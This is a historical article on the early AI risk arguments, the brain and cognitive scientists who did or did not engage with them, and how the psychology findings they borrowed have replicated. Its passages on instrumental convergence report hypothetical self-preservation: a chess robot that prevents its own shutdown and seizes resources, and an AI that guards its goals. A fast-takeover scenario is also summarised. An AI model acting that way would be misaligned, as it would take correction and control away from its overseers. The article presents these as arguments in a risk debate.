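# Neuroscience and psychology in the early arguments about AI risk

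## What did the early AI risk arguments claim about minds?

Between about 2000 and 2014, a small group of programmers, philosophers and futurists developed an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm. They wrote about a machine that could do whatever human minds can do and more, and said little about the software of their day. Because no such machine existed, they had to reason from general claims about what intelligence is, how it might grow, where goals come from and what people value. Brain scientists and psychologists study several of the same questions.

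The early arguments about AI risk started from an older paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers on AI risk liked to quote that passage, but Good also thought that the machine's designers would have to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. Much of the paper concerns a theory of memory and meaning that he adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that the brain represents things through groups of neurons that become active together. The paper grew partly out of a 1962 talk at a neuropsychiatric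 institute in Los Angeles, according to a footnote reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

The argument gained institutions from 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. His first aim was to speed AI up, but he soon came to see the technology as dangerous. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) analysed how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford to study humanity's long-term prospects and the threats to them. LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky started in 2009, became a place to argue the details and collect the history. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), for example, gave a timeline of early ideas. The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute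 (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its fullest statement. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book and judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it.

### The argument, step by step

The argument begins with the possibility of a machine as capable as a human. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the Singularity Institute's position, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) did not predict when such a machine would be built. They conceded that AI researchers had underestimated the difficulty ever since the 1956 Dartmouth Conference, where the field took its name, but denied that this meant AI would never succeed. Researchers in 2010 had better algorithms, more data and faster hardware than their predecessors, and some insights from neuroscience. The rest of the argument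 requires only that such a machine is possible and that nobody can safely rule it out for the coming decades.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains. For example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Bostrom used the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Both definitions concern what a system gets done, and neither mentions consciousness, emotion or a body.

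The next claim is that an AI's ability could rise very fast. The term "intelligence explosion" came to mean a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in ability that begins once an AI can improve AI. Whether this would happen depends on what Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are how much a system gains when it uses its ability to make itself more able, and how much that gain helps with the next round of improvement.

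He used a nuclear reactor to distinguish the possible answers, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split atoms, which releases more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produces is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons are released after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

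For an AI, the equivalent of *k* below 1 is a "fizzle". Suppose each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so that work *w* yields an improvement of only log(*w*). Reinvesting that improvement gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is hardly any larger. If *w* is a million units, the natural logarithm is about 13.8, and adding those 13.8 units to *w* raises the result by roughly 0.00001. With *k* slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth, a view that Yudkowsky cautiously attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. With *k* well above 1, a single system improves itself quickly by rewriting its own software or getting more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

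Yudkowsky leaned towards the last of these, partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not seem to become exponentially harder to produce. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection working on brains, and it is unclear how far it applies to engineers working on code. He presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

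Speed matters much more if a very intelligent machine can't be relied on to be good, and the orthogonality thesis is the claim that it can't. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions in extreme cases. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

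Bostrom used his narrow sense of "intelligence" to answer the obvious objection that anything so intelligent would see that counting sand is pointless. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan brilliantly, and planning ability is what makes a system powerful. Yudkowsky instead argued for the thesis by describing how such an agent could be built. If a program can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, then connecting it to something that carries out those actions produces a capable agent whose only goal is paperclips.

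These arguments concern what is possible and leave open which goals engineers would actually produce. Bostrom noted that the thesis did not mean it would be easy in practice to give a machine any chosen goal. But he also wrote that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That prediction about engineering needs a different kind of evidence than a claim about what is possible.

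The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and continued operation, so even a machine built to count sand might be dangerous. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the early version. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk he gave in March 2008 and later posted, used the example of a robot built to play chess. Even if nobody has programmed it to fear death or love property, the robot will act to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more chess and that future scores very badly by its own measure. It will also try to acquire more matter, energy and computing time, because these would allow more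 chess or better chess.

Bostrom listed five such convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, better technology, and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody thinks they have a drive to do it. He also said that the value of these goals depends on the agent's situation. For instance, an agent with reliable expert advisers may gain little from becoming more intelligent, and an agent without the right technology may find extra resources not worth acquiring.

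The Singularity Institute's summary used Gandhi to illustrate why an agent would try to keep its goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected most goals to be stable in this way, provided that the system could foresee the effects of its changes to itself. A machine would then protect its initial goals, good or bad, through any number of self-improvements, so the goals it started with would matter a great deal.

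The writers thought good goals are hard to specify. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper listed the "complexity of value" as a core thesis, alongside the three already described. According to this thesis, happiness, freedom, justice, beauty and the other things people care about do not reduce to one another or to a short formula, so an instruction such as "make humans happy" leaves out most of what matters. The problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend was usually called "Friendly AI" in these years, and later "alignment".

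Together, the steps describe a machine that harms people out of indifference. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. They dismissed the science-fiction robot rebellion, in which machines come to resent their low status as primates might. The conclusion was also conditional. Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI was possible in principle, and that larger returns on reinvestment would make what people did beforehand matter more but would not determine whether the result was good or bad.

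### Kurzweil's forecasts were a different claim

Many people first heard of these ideas through Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist who drew far more cheerful conclusions. He extrapolated from the history of technology. Business Insider's *KURZWEIL* reported his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and he expected the "Singularity", a period of change so fast that it would transform human life irreversibly, around 2045. The introduction to an interview that the World Economic Forum (2017) republished describes him as welcoming the day when computers surpass human intelligence. In *Don’t Fear Artificial Intelligence*, which Time ran in December 2014, Kurzweil acknowledged the dangers and wrote of a moral imperative to realise the promise of AI "while controlling the peril". He expected people to manage these dangers, as they had managed earlier ones.

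The two camps used much of the same vocabulary, and for some years they worked together on a conference. Kurzweil helped to start the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran from 2006 to 2012, and spoke there repeatedly. In a post that MIRI (2007) published on its blog, Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the Singularity. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, matches each school to its best-known proponent. Kurzweil's school is "Accelerating Change", which holds that technology feeds on itself and follows smooth curves, so its progress is fairly predictable. The "Event Horizon" school belongs to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who held that a future with minds smarter than ours is different in kind from anything before it. The third school, the "Intelligence Explosion", is Good's.

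The risk argument grew out of Good's idea and did not depend on Kurzweil's curves. The Singularity Institute's summary contradicted one common reading of those curves, since Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that faster chips would not solve. If a neuroscientist shows that the brain is much harder to understand than Kurzweil supposed, that is a good reason to doubt his dates, and it may also make the danger less urgent. It does not show that a human-level machine, whenever it arrived, would have harmless goals, but readers can easily think it does if they use "the Singularity" to mean both Kurzweil's forecast and the risk argument.

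### Where the sciences of mind could speak

Four fields were relevant to the early arguments about AI risk. Neuroscience studies the structure and function of nervous systems. Computational neuroscience builds mathematical and computer models of how neurons and circuits process information. Cognitive psychology studies perception, memory, reasoning and decision-making, mostly by experiment. Evolutionary psychology explains mental traits as products of natural selection in ancestral environments.

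Neuroscience was most obviously relevant to the question of how hard it would be to build human-level intelligence. If engineers must first understand the brain, as Good hinted, neuroscientists are best placed to estimate how long that will take. If not, the brain may still indicate how much computing power is enough, or serve as something to copy. In its summary, the Singularity Institute invited neuroscientists to investigate emulations of individual people with known motives as one possible route to safe AI.

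The early arguments also assumed, mostly without saying so, that intelligence does not need a body. Omohundro told his audience that he didn't care whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, as long as it pursued a goal. In Yudkowsky's scenario of a fast intelligence explosion, a program works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular machinery. Anyone who thinks that intelligence grows out of sensing and moving in the world would object to this scenario from the start, because the program has never had a body or a childhood.

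Another question was what a machine would want. In a draft chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) drew on evolutionary psychology to argue that humans share their complex emotional machinery because natural selection built it into the whole species. He pictured humanity as a tiny circle on a huge map of possible minds. A machine that came about in some other way need not share our kindness or spite. But if evolution also gave us our pursuit of power, a machine need not share that either, and the same reasoning counts against the risk argument.

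The last premise concerns whether anyone could write down human values or a machine could learn them. Yudkowsky and colleagues made the psychological claim that people cannot see the complexity of their own values by introspection. They suggested that an AI might instead learn what people value by watching them, asking them questions or scanning their brains. Each method needs a theory of how values show up in behaviour, speech or neural activity, and a way to distinguish what a person values from what they do by mistake.

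## Which brain and cognitive scientists took part?

The seven Singularity Summits provide the best record of who took part, because people who wrote about AI risk spoke there alongside working scientists. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the organisers' own page, lists the talks at each summit and gives the usual attendance as more than 800.

Many people who study minds trained in another field. Irene Pepperberg, who taught a grey parrot to use English words, has a doctorate in chemical physics, and Terry Sejnowski, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, has one in physics. The table therefore counts a speaker as a brain or cognitive scientist if they had a doctorate in neuroscience or psychology, or if they worked mainly in one of those fields or in cognitive science. The yearly totals include everyone named on MIRI's list who gave a talk or joined a debate or public conversation,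 but not people who only introduced the event or sat on a panel.

| Year | Speakers | Brain and cognitive scientists | Names | Close cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 1 | Douglas Hofstadter | – |
| 2007 | 19 | 0 | – | – |
| 2008 | 17 | 0 | – | Dharmendra Modha |
| 2009 | 24 | 4 | Ed Boyden, Randal Koene, Gary Marcus, Anders Sandberg | David Chalmers, Stuart Hameroff |
| 2010 | 20 | 5 | Demis Hassabis, Brian Litt, Irene Pepperberg, Terry Sejnowski, John Tooby | Shane Legg |
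| 2011 | 25 | 1 | Christof Koch | – |
| 2012 | 17 | 2 | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker | Temple Grandin, Melanie Mitchell |

That makes 13 of 133 appearances, or about one in ten. Six close cases could also be counted, which would raise the share to one in seven. Modha was a computer scientist who led brain simulation work at IBM, and Mitchell is a computer scientist who has studied how people make analogies. Chalmers is a philosopher of mind. Legg was an AI researcher with a post in a neuroscience unit. Grandin, an animal scientist, spoke about differences in how people think. The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* described Hameroff as an anaesthesiologist and "consciousness theorist".

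Nine of the 13 spoke in 2009 or 2010, when they made up a fifth of the speakers. None of them spoke at more than one Summit. Kurzweil spoke at all seven, and Yudkowsky at five.

### What the scientists talked about

None of the 13 gave a talk with risk, safety or Friendly AI in its title. Koch spoke on the neurobiology and mathematics of consciousness, Litt on brain–machine interfaces and Pepperberg on nonhuman intelligence. Sejnowski argued that reverse-engineering brains was within reach. According to the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*, he also debated the cell biologist Dennis Bray on whether anyone would soon emulate biological systems realistically. The debate left open what such an emulation would do.

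Other speakers gave the talks whose titles referred to danger. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks in 2006, Yudkowsky on "the challenge of Friendly AI" in 2007, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Singularity Institute, on the Singularity's "promise and peril" in 2012.

A talk's title may not show whether the speaker discussed danger, so reports from the audience are useful. The science blogger Razib Khan described nearly every talk that year in *Singularity Summit 2009*. Marcus, a psychology professor at New York University, argued that the human mind is imperfectly engineered and has plenty of room for improvement, with memory as his main example. Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, described how to control neurons with light. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that covered the event live, found Boyden's subject more practical and immediate than the rest of the programme.

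In Khan's account, the speakers who dealt with risk were Yudkowsky and his colleague Anna Salamon. Yudkowsky's talk, "Cognitive biases and giant risks", was about psychology. Khan's summary was that most people are stupid and that one should read *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a collection of research papers that Kahneman co-edited. The 2009 Summit had a cognitive psychologist on the programme, but it was Yudkowsky, an AI writer with no degree in cognitive psychology, who applied the field to catastrophe.

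Other speakers also avoided the topic. The 2009 programme included talks on electric cars, quantum computing and longevity supplements. The New Atlantis wrote that even Salamon's opening talk seemed to dwell much more on the promise than on the peril. But the brain scientists, unlike a speaker on electric cars, had expert knowledge of several premises of the risk argument.

Hofstadter came closest to the subject. He trained as a physicist, became a professor of cognitive science at Indiana University and won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about how a self could arise from mechanical parts. For some years before the first Summit, he had been thinking about machines that might overtake people. In April 2000 he organised a symposium at Stanford whose participants included Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity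 by 2100?* reports on that symposium.

Hofstadter, one of the few experts who took part, spoke at the 2006 Summit on "trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The blog post *Is the singularity near?* (2006) called him one of the less hostile sceptics. He doubted the short timescales and the promises of immortality, according to another post, *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*. But he also worried that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them.

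Kahneman's appearance at the 2012 Summit shows that an expert could take part without discussing AI risk. He had a doctorate in psychology from Berkeley and a Nobel Prize in economics for his research on judgement, and AI risk writers relied heavily on that research. He answered questions by video link in the *Q&A* that opened the Summit's second day. The moderator asked him about intuition, free will, self-control and the limits of expertise. Nobody asked whether advanced AI might be dangerous, and Kahneman did not bring it up.

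Kahneman commented on the audience's way of reasoning. He had "grave doubts about long-term prediction of any kind" and thought that people judge a story about the future by how coherent it is and whether they can imagine an alternative. He found the Singularity scenario especially appealing because it looks inevitable, and added that "inevitable things don't always happen". The last question was whether an AI could help people overcome their biases. He answered with a story about a former professor of his, a logician, who had said that computers would never understand language, and by "never" meant at least 20 years.

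His warning about coherent stories applies to forecasts of both doom and paradise. It is weaker against the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, because that claim is not a prediction of events. A longer session might have separated the forecasts from that claim, but the discussion ended there.

### The insiders came from computational neuroscience

A few people with training in brain science worked in the community for years. One was Bostrom, although he is usually described as a philosopher. He earned a master's degree in computational neuroscience at King's College London before his doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics.

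Anders Sandberg earned a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm University in 2003, with a thesis on neural network models of memory. He then joined Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and stayed until it closed in 2024. His main technical contribution to the debate was on whole brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces a particular brain's internal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. He and Bostrom wrote up the results of a 2007 Oxford workshop on the subject.

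Randal Koene attended the same workshop. Luke Muehlhauser described Koene's career when he interviewed him for MIRI's blog. Koene earned a master's in electrical engineering at Delft and a doctorate in computational neuroscience in the psychology department at McGill University. He worked at Boston University's Center for Memory and Brain and directed a neuroengineering department at Tecnalia, a large Spanish research organisation. He proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and later founded Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes the idea.

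Sandberg and Koene spoke one after the other at the 2009 Summit. Sandberg explained how brain emulation might be done, and Koene argued that people should do it. Khan was not persuaded by Koene, and thought that emulation seemed a little at cross-purposes with the discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. An emulation would copy a mind that already has human motives, whereas the risk argument was mostly about machines that engineers would design from scratch, with motives that might be nothing like ours.

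All three insiders had therefore trained in the same branch of brain science, the one closest to computer science. That training prepared them well to judge whether software could reproduce a brain, but less well to discuss how children acquire values or why people act against their own judgement, which developmental and social psychologists study.

### The builders

For Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the Summit was a step towards founding a company. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before taking a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed for forming memories, and found that they also had trouble imagining new experiences. Legg, a New Zealander, was an AI researcher. His doctoral thesis in Switzerland, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), proposed a mathematical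 measure of intelligence and discussed the dangers of very intelligent machines. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research.

They met at UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, where both held research posts, and founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of the Hassabis family. Both spoke at the Summit that August. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine feature on the company in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, opens with Hassabis, aged 34 and visibly nervous, walking to the podium to talk about different approaches to building AGI. He proposed combining machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how brain circuits and regions work together. Through the Summit, the founders also met Peter Thiel, an investor who had helped start it and who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google bought the company in 2014.

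Legg took the risk argument seriously early on. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Hassabis has become more outspoken over time. At an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading AI companies and called for regulation that could keep up with them.

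Dario Amodei also started in brain science but did not enter the debate through the Summits. His 2011 physics doctorate at Princeton was on the collective behaviour of neural circuits, and he helped develop ways of recording from many retinal cells at once. After a research post at Stanford's medical school, he worked on AI at Baidu, Google and then OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he co-wrote, recast worries about advanced AI as problems that machine learning researchers could study. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021 and now runs it.

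So some people trained in brain science did engage with AI risk for years, but they did so as AI developers, and by then few of their colleagues would have called them neuroscientists. Their training alone can't explain their concern, since Legg was worried about AI before he joined a neuroscience unit.

### Guests and outside critics

Most of the 13 speakers were guests who presented work they were already doing and then went back to it. Pinker was typical. *Human Nature's Pathologist*, Zimmer's profile of Pinker for the *New York Times*, describes his path from McGill to graduate work at Harvard on how people picture three-dimensional space. His 2012 Summit talk, "A History of Violence", shared its title with a lecture from the year before, in which Pinker (2011) said that violence had fallen dramatically all over the world. He later became a prominent critic of the idea that an intelligent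 machine would want power, but he made that case outside the Summit.

Other critics never joined the community's events. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University who had connected monkeys' brains to robotic arms, maintained that no computer could emulate a brain, because the most important features of consciousness come from "unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells". When Muehlhauser asked Koene about this, he called it a wild claim without evidence. Koene pointed out that neuroscientists, including Nicolelis, use computer models of neurons all the time. He also thought that the brain does a lot to make its own signals reliable, for example by having many neurons carry the same message.

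An interviewer read one scientist's position to the other, who replied to it. The exchange concerned only emulation. If Nicolelis was right, nobody would upload a human mind, but engineers might still build a dangerous machine that worked some other way.

The closest thing to a formal meeting between the community and its academic critics was an exchange in print. Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit, and the invitation led him to write a long paper, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). In it he defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion and discussed how people might keep the resulting systems safe and whether a person could survive being uploaded to a computer. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a symposium of 26 responses, followed by a reply from Chalmers.

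Only three contributors clearly belonged to the sciences of brain and behaviour: the Oxford neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the psychologist Susan Blackmore and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn. Most of the responses came from philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz, and computer scientists, including the AI researchers Drew McDermott, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Other contributors included the economist Robin Hanson, a physicist, a science fiction writer and the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who argued that intelligence needs a body.

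Three out of 26 is close to the proportion at the Summits. The choice of journal probably affected both who wrote and what they wrote about. Readers of a journal about consciousness care a lot about whether an uploaded copy of a person would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Blackmore's response, "She Won't Be Me", was about that question. Computer scientists made the most practical proposals about danger. Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, wrote about how to confine an AI.

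### Lists of worried experts

By 2015 famous people such as Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had expressed concern about AI, and sceptics replied that the people who worked on AI were not worried. The blogger Scott Alexander responded with a widely read list of experts who were worried. He included only prestigious researchers from universities or industry, and his rule, which Krakovna (2015) quoted in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, required them "to be involved in AI and machine learning".

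The rule suited his purpose, since the dispute was about what AI researchers thought. It also excluded neuroscientists and psychologists who shared the concern, however relevant their work. Anyone using the list to find out which experts took AI risk seriously would have concluded that the relevant expertise was in computer science.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* drew from a much wider group. It is a single sentence that calls for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis, Legg and Amodei all signed. So did a number of people who had spent their careers on brains and behaviour:

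- Stephen Grossberg of Boston University, who has built mathematical models of neural circuits since the 1960s
- Anders Lansner of Stockholm, in whose research group Sandberg had done his doctoral work
- Matthew Botvinick, a cognitive neuroscientist who had moved to DeepMind
- Simon Thorpe, who studies vision at the French research agency CNRS
- Dean Mobbs, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Caltech
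- the psychologists James Pennebaker, Helena Matute and Joshua Greene

The Center for AI Safety sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", with no separate category for brain and cognitive scientists. It put Grossberg, Lansner, Botvinick and Thorpe in the first group, and Mobbs and Pennebaker in the second, along with politicians, physicists and the musician Grimes.

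The signatures are evidence that concern had spread among brain scientists by 2023, but they are poor evidence about the earlier period. The statement came six months after the release of ChatGPT, when many people were changing their minds. Hofstadter, for example, said in an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* that progress in neural networks had overturned his expectations, and he had come to fear that machines would soon eclipse humanity. Signing a one-sentence statement also takes only a few minutes and does not commit anyone to work on the problem.

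### Attendance or sustained engagement?

Brain and cognitive scientists were absent from the 2007 and 2008 Summits, but the organisers invited them in other years, and some of the most distinguished people in these fields came. Poor attendance therefore explains only a small part of any gap between these fields and the risk argument. Thirteen scientists came once each, mostly to talk about other subjects, and the organisers do not seem to have pressed them on the claims about minds that the argument depended on.

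Brain and cognitive scientists may have had more contact with AI risk writers than the speaker lists show. In 2010 Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, discussed narrow and general intelligence on a panel with Yudkowsky and Legg. Conversations offstage left even less of a record. Khan said he went to the Summits mainly to socialise and expected to gain more from the people he met than from the talks, and DeepMind's founders found an investor there.

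Still, lasting engagement would have produced other evidence, such as joint papers, research posts or a series of replies and counter-replies. There is some for emulation, because Sandberg and Koene kept working on it, but much less for the psychology of values, motivation and judgement. The opportunities also became fewer. After the 2012 Summit, the institute sold the conference to Singularity University, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The early AI risk writers got most of their knowledge of psychology from what psychologists had published.

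## What did AI risk writers borrow from psychology?

In psychology, AI risk writers drew most on the heuristics and biases programme, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on systematic errors in human judgement. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough answer quickly, and a bias is the error it produces in some cases. Yudkowsky surveyed these errors in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), written for a book on catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. He covered much of the same material in blog posts, first on Overcoming Bias, where he wrote alongside Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong.

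Most of the borrowed findings helped explain why people might neglect a danger to the whole species. People who live on flood plains seem to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and nobody remembers a human extinction. Concern also barely grows with the number of victims. When researchers asked how much extra tax people would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds, the average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

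### Linda the bank teller

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 undergraduates a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Asked to rank eight statements about her by probability, 89% of the students ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first statement can't be more probable than the second.

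The students seem to have judged how probable each statement was by how well it fitted the description. Offering money did not prevent this kind of error. In another experiment, 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of green and red throws of a die with four green faces and two red ones. 65% chose GRGRRR, although RGRRR was also on offer. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green throw in front, so anyone who won with it would have won with the shorter one too. Starting from any given throw, the chance of RGRRR is 2/243, or about 0.8%, and the chance of GRGRRR is two-thirds of that.

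Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a 1982 congress, one group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations, and gave a significantly higher probability.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should distrust detailed stories about the future, because each added detail makes a story more convincing and less likely. He applied this to reassuring stories as well as frightening ones. For example, someone might say that nanotechnology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first, keep it secret and then build a perfect defence. That argument works only if all three things happen.

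People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Yudkowsky put human extinction in this category because any one of many risks could cause it.

This is a good reason to take catastrophic risks seriously as a group, but its implications for AI are less clear. The early argument about AI risk was partly a chain of steps that all had to hold. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of holding, all five will hold only 33% of the time. Defenders can reply that the detailed scenarios are illustrations and that many different routes lead to the same disaster, and the Linda experiment can't settle which description is right.

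Critics of the Linda experiment suspected that students had read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and *not* a feminist". In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes Yudkowsky's reply, which cited a version where nobody saw both statements. Those who saw the feminist bank teller statement gave it an average rank of 3.3, where 1 is the most probable, and those who saw the bank teller statement gave it 4.4.

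Kahneman and one of the critics, Ralph Hertwig, later ran experiments together to settle the matter, with mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). One group estimated that 10 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, on average, while a separate group estimated that 19 were both bank tellers and feminists. More careful wording made no difference, which counts against the language explanation.

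But participants didn't commit the fallacy when judging a second character, James, who grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and went to Asia to learn crafts. They guessed that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and that 15 were both Republicans and artists. The fallacy does occur in the most famous case, but it depends on the description, so a critic can't assume that every detailed forecast has misled its readers.

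### How the other findings fared

Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, has replicated very well. In the original experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Its anchoring questions were different, such as the height of Mount Everest, and the effect appeared in every sample. The effect was larger than in the study being repeated, though that study had measured it differently.

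Yudkowsky suspected that the *Terminator* films anchor people's ideas about AI much as a number from a spun wheel anchored their estimates in an experiment. This goes well beyond the evidence, which is about numbers, not films. Even with numbers the effect has limits. In *Replicating anchoring effects*, Collins quotes an experiment that found only very weak anchoring in what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none for lotteries.

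The usual explanation of anchoring is more doubtful than the effect itself. It holds that people start at the anchor, adjust towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues found no evidence for this kind of adjustment. Yudkowsky had relied on this explanation to criticise asking experts for a best guess first and for upper and lower limits afterwards. He argued that experts will move too little from their guess and give limits that are too narrow. His advice might still be good, but it would need a different justification.

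He also cited a shop experiment by Brian Wansink, a food researcher, in which a sign saying "Limit 12 per customer" led people to buy more soup. According to the University of Illinois' *Supermarket Displays that Doubled Sales* (1998), signs that mentioned a number nearly doubled what a typical shopper bought. Wansink later moved to Cornell University, which found in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. The Associated Press (2018) reported that Wansink admitted some mistakes but denied fraud. Cornell's finding did not single out the soup study, but the study is now weak support for an argument.

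The affect heuristic has replicated better. People who feel good about a technology tend to judge it both useful and safe, even though useful technologies can be very dangerous. Yudkowsky recognised this in himself. He had once expected AI to bring the largest benefits of any technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the main experiment and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. They did not replicate one result, that telling people a technology had few benefits made them think it riskier.

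Of the borrowed findings, one that Yudkowsky used to warn his readers has the weakest record. The political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had reported that students' views became more extreme after they read balanced arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and that politically knowledgeable students were the most biased. Yudkowsky inferred that learning about biases can make people worse thinkers by giving them more ways to dismiss arguments they dislike.

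Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, ran two experiments with the same basic design, using an AI to write arguments about whatever issue each participant cared about most. Opinions did not become more extreme in these experiments, but they did in later ones, where the arguments were harsh personal attacks on the participant's position. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a related claim on a large national sample. Americans who were better with numbers read a table of data more accurately, whether or not the result suited their politics. So Yudkowsky's warning may still be sensible advice, but it has lost much of its experimental support.

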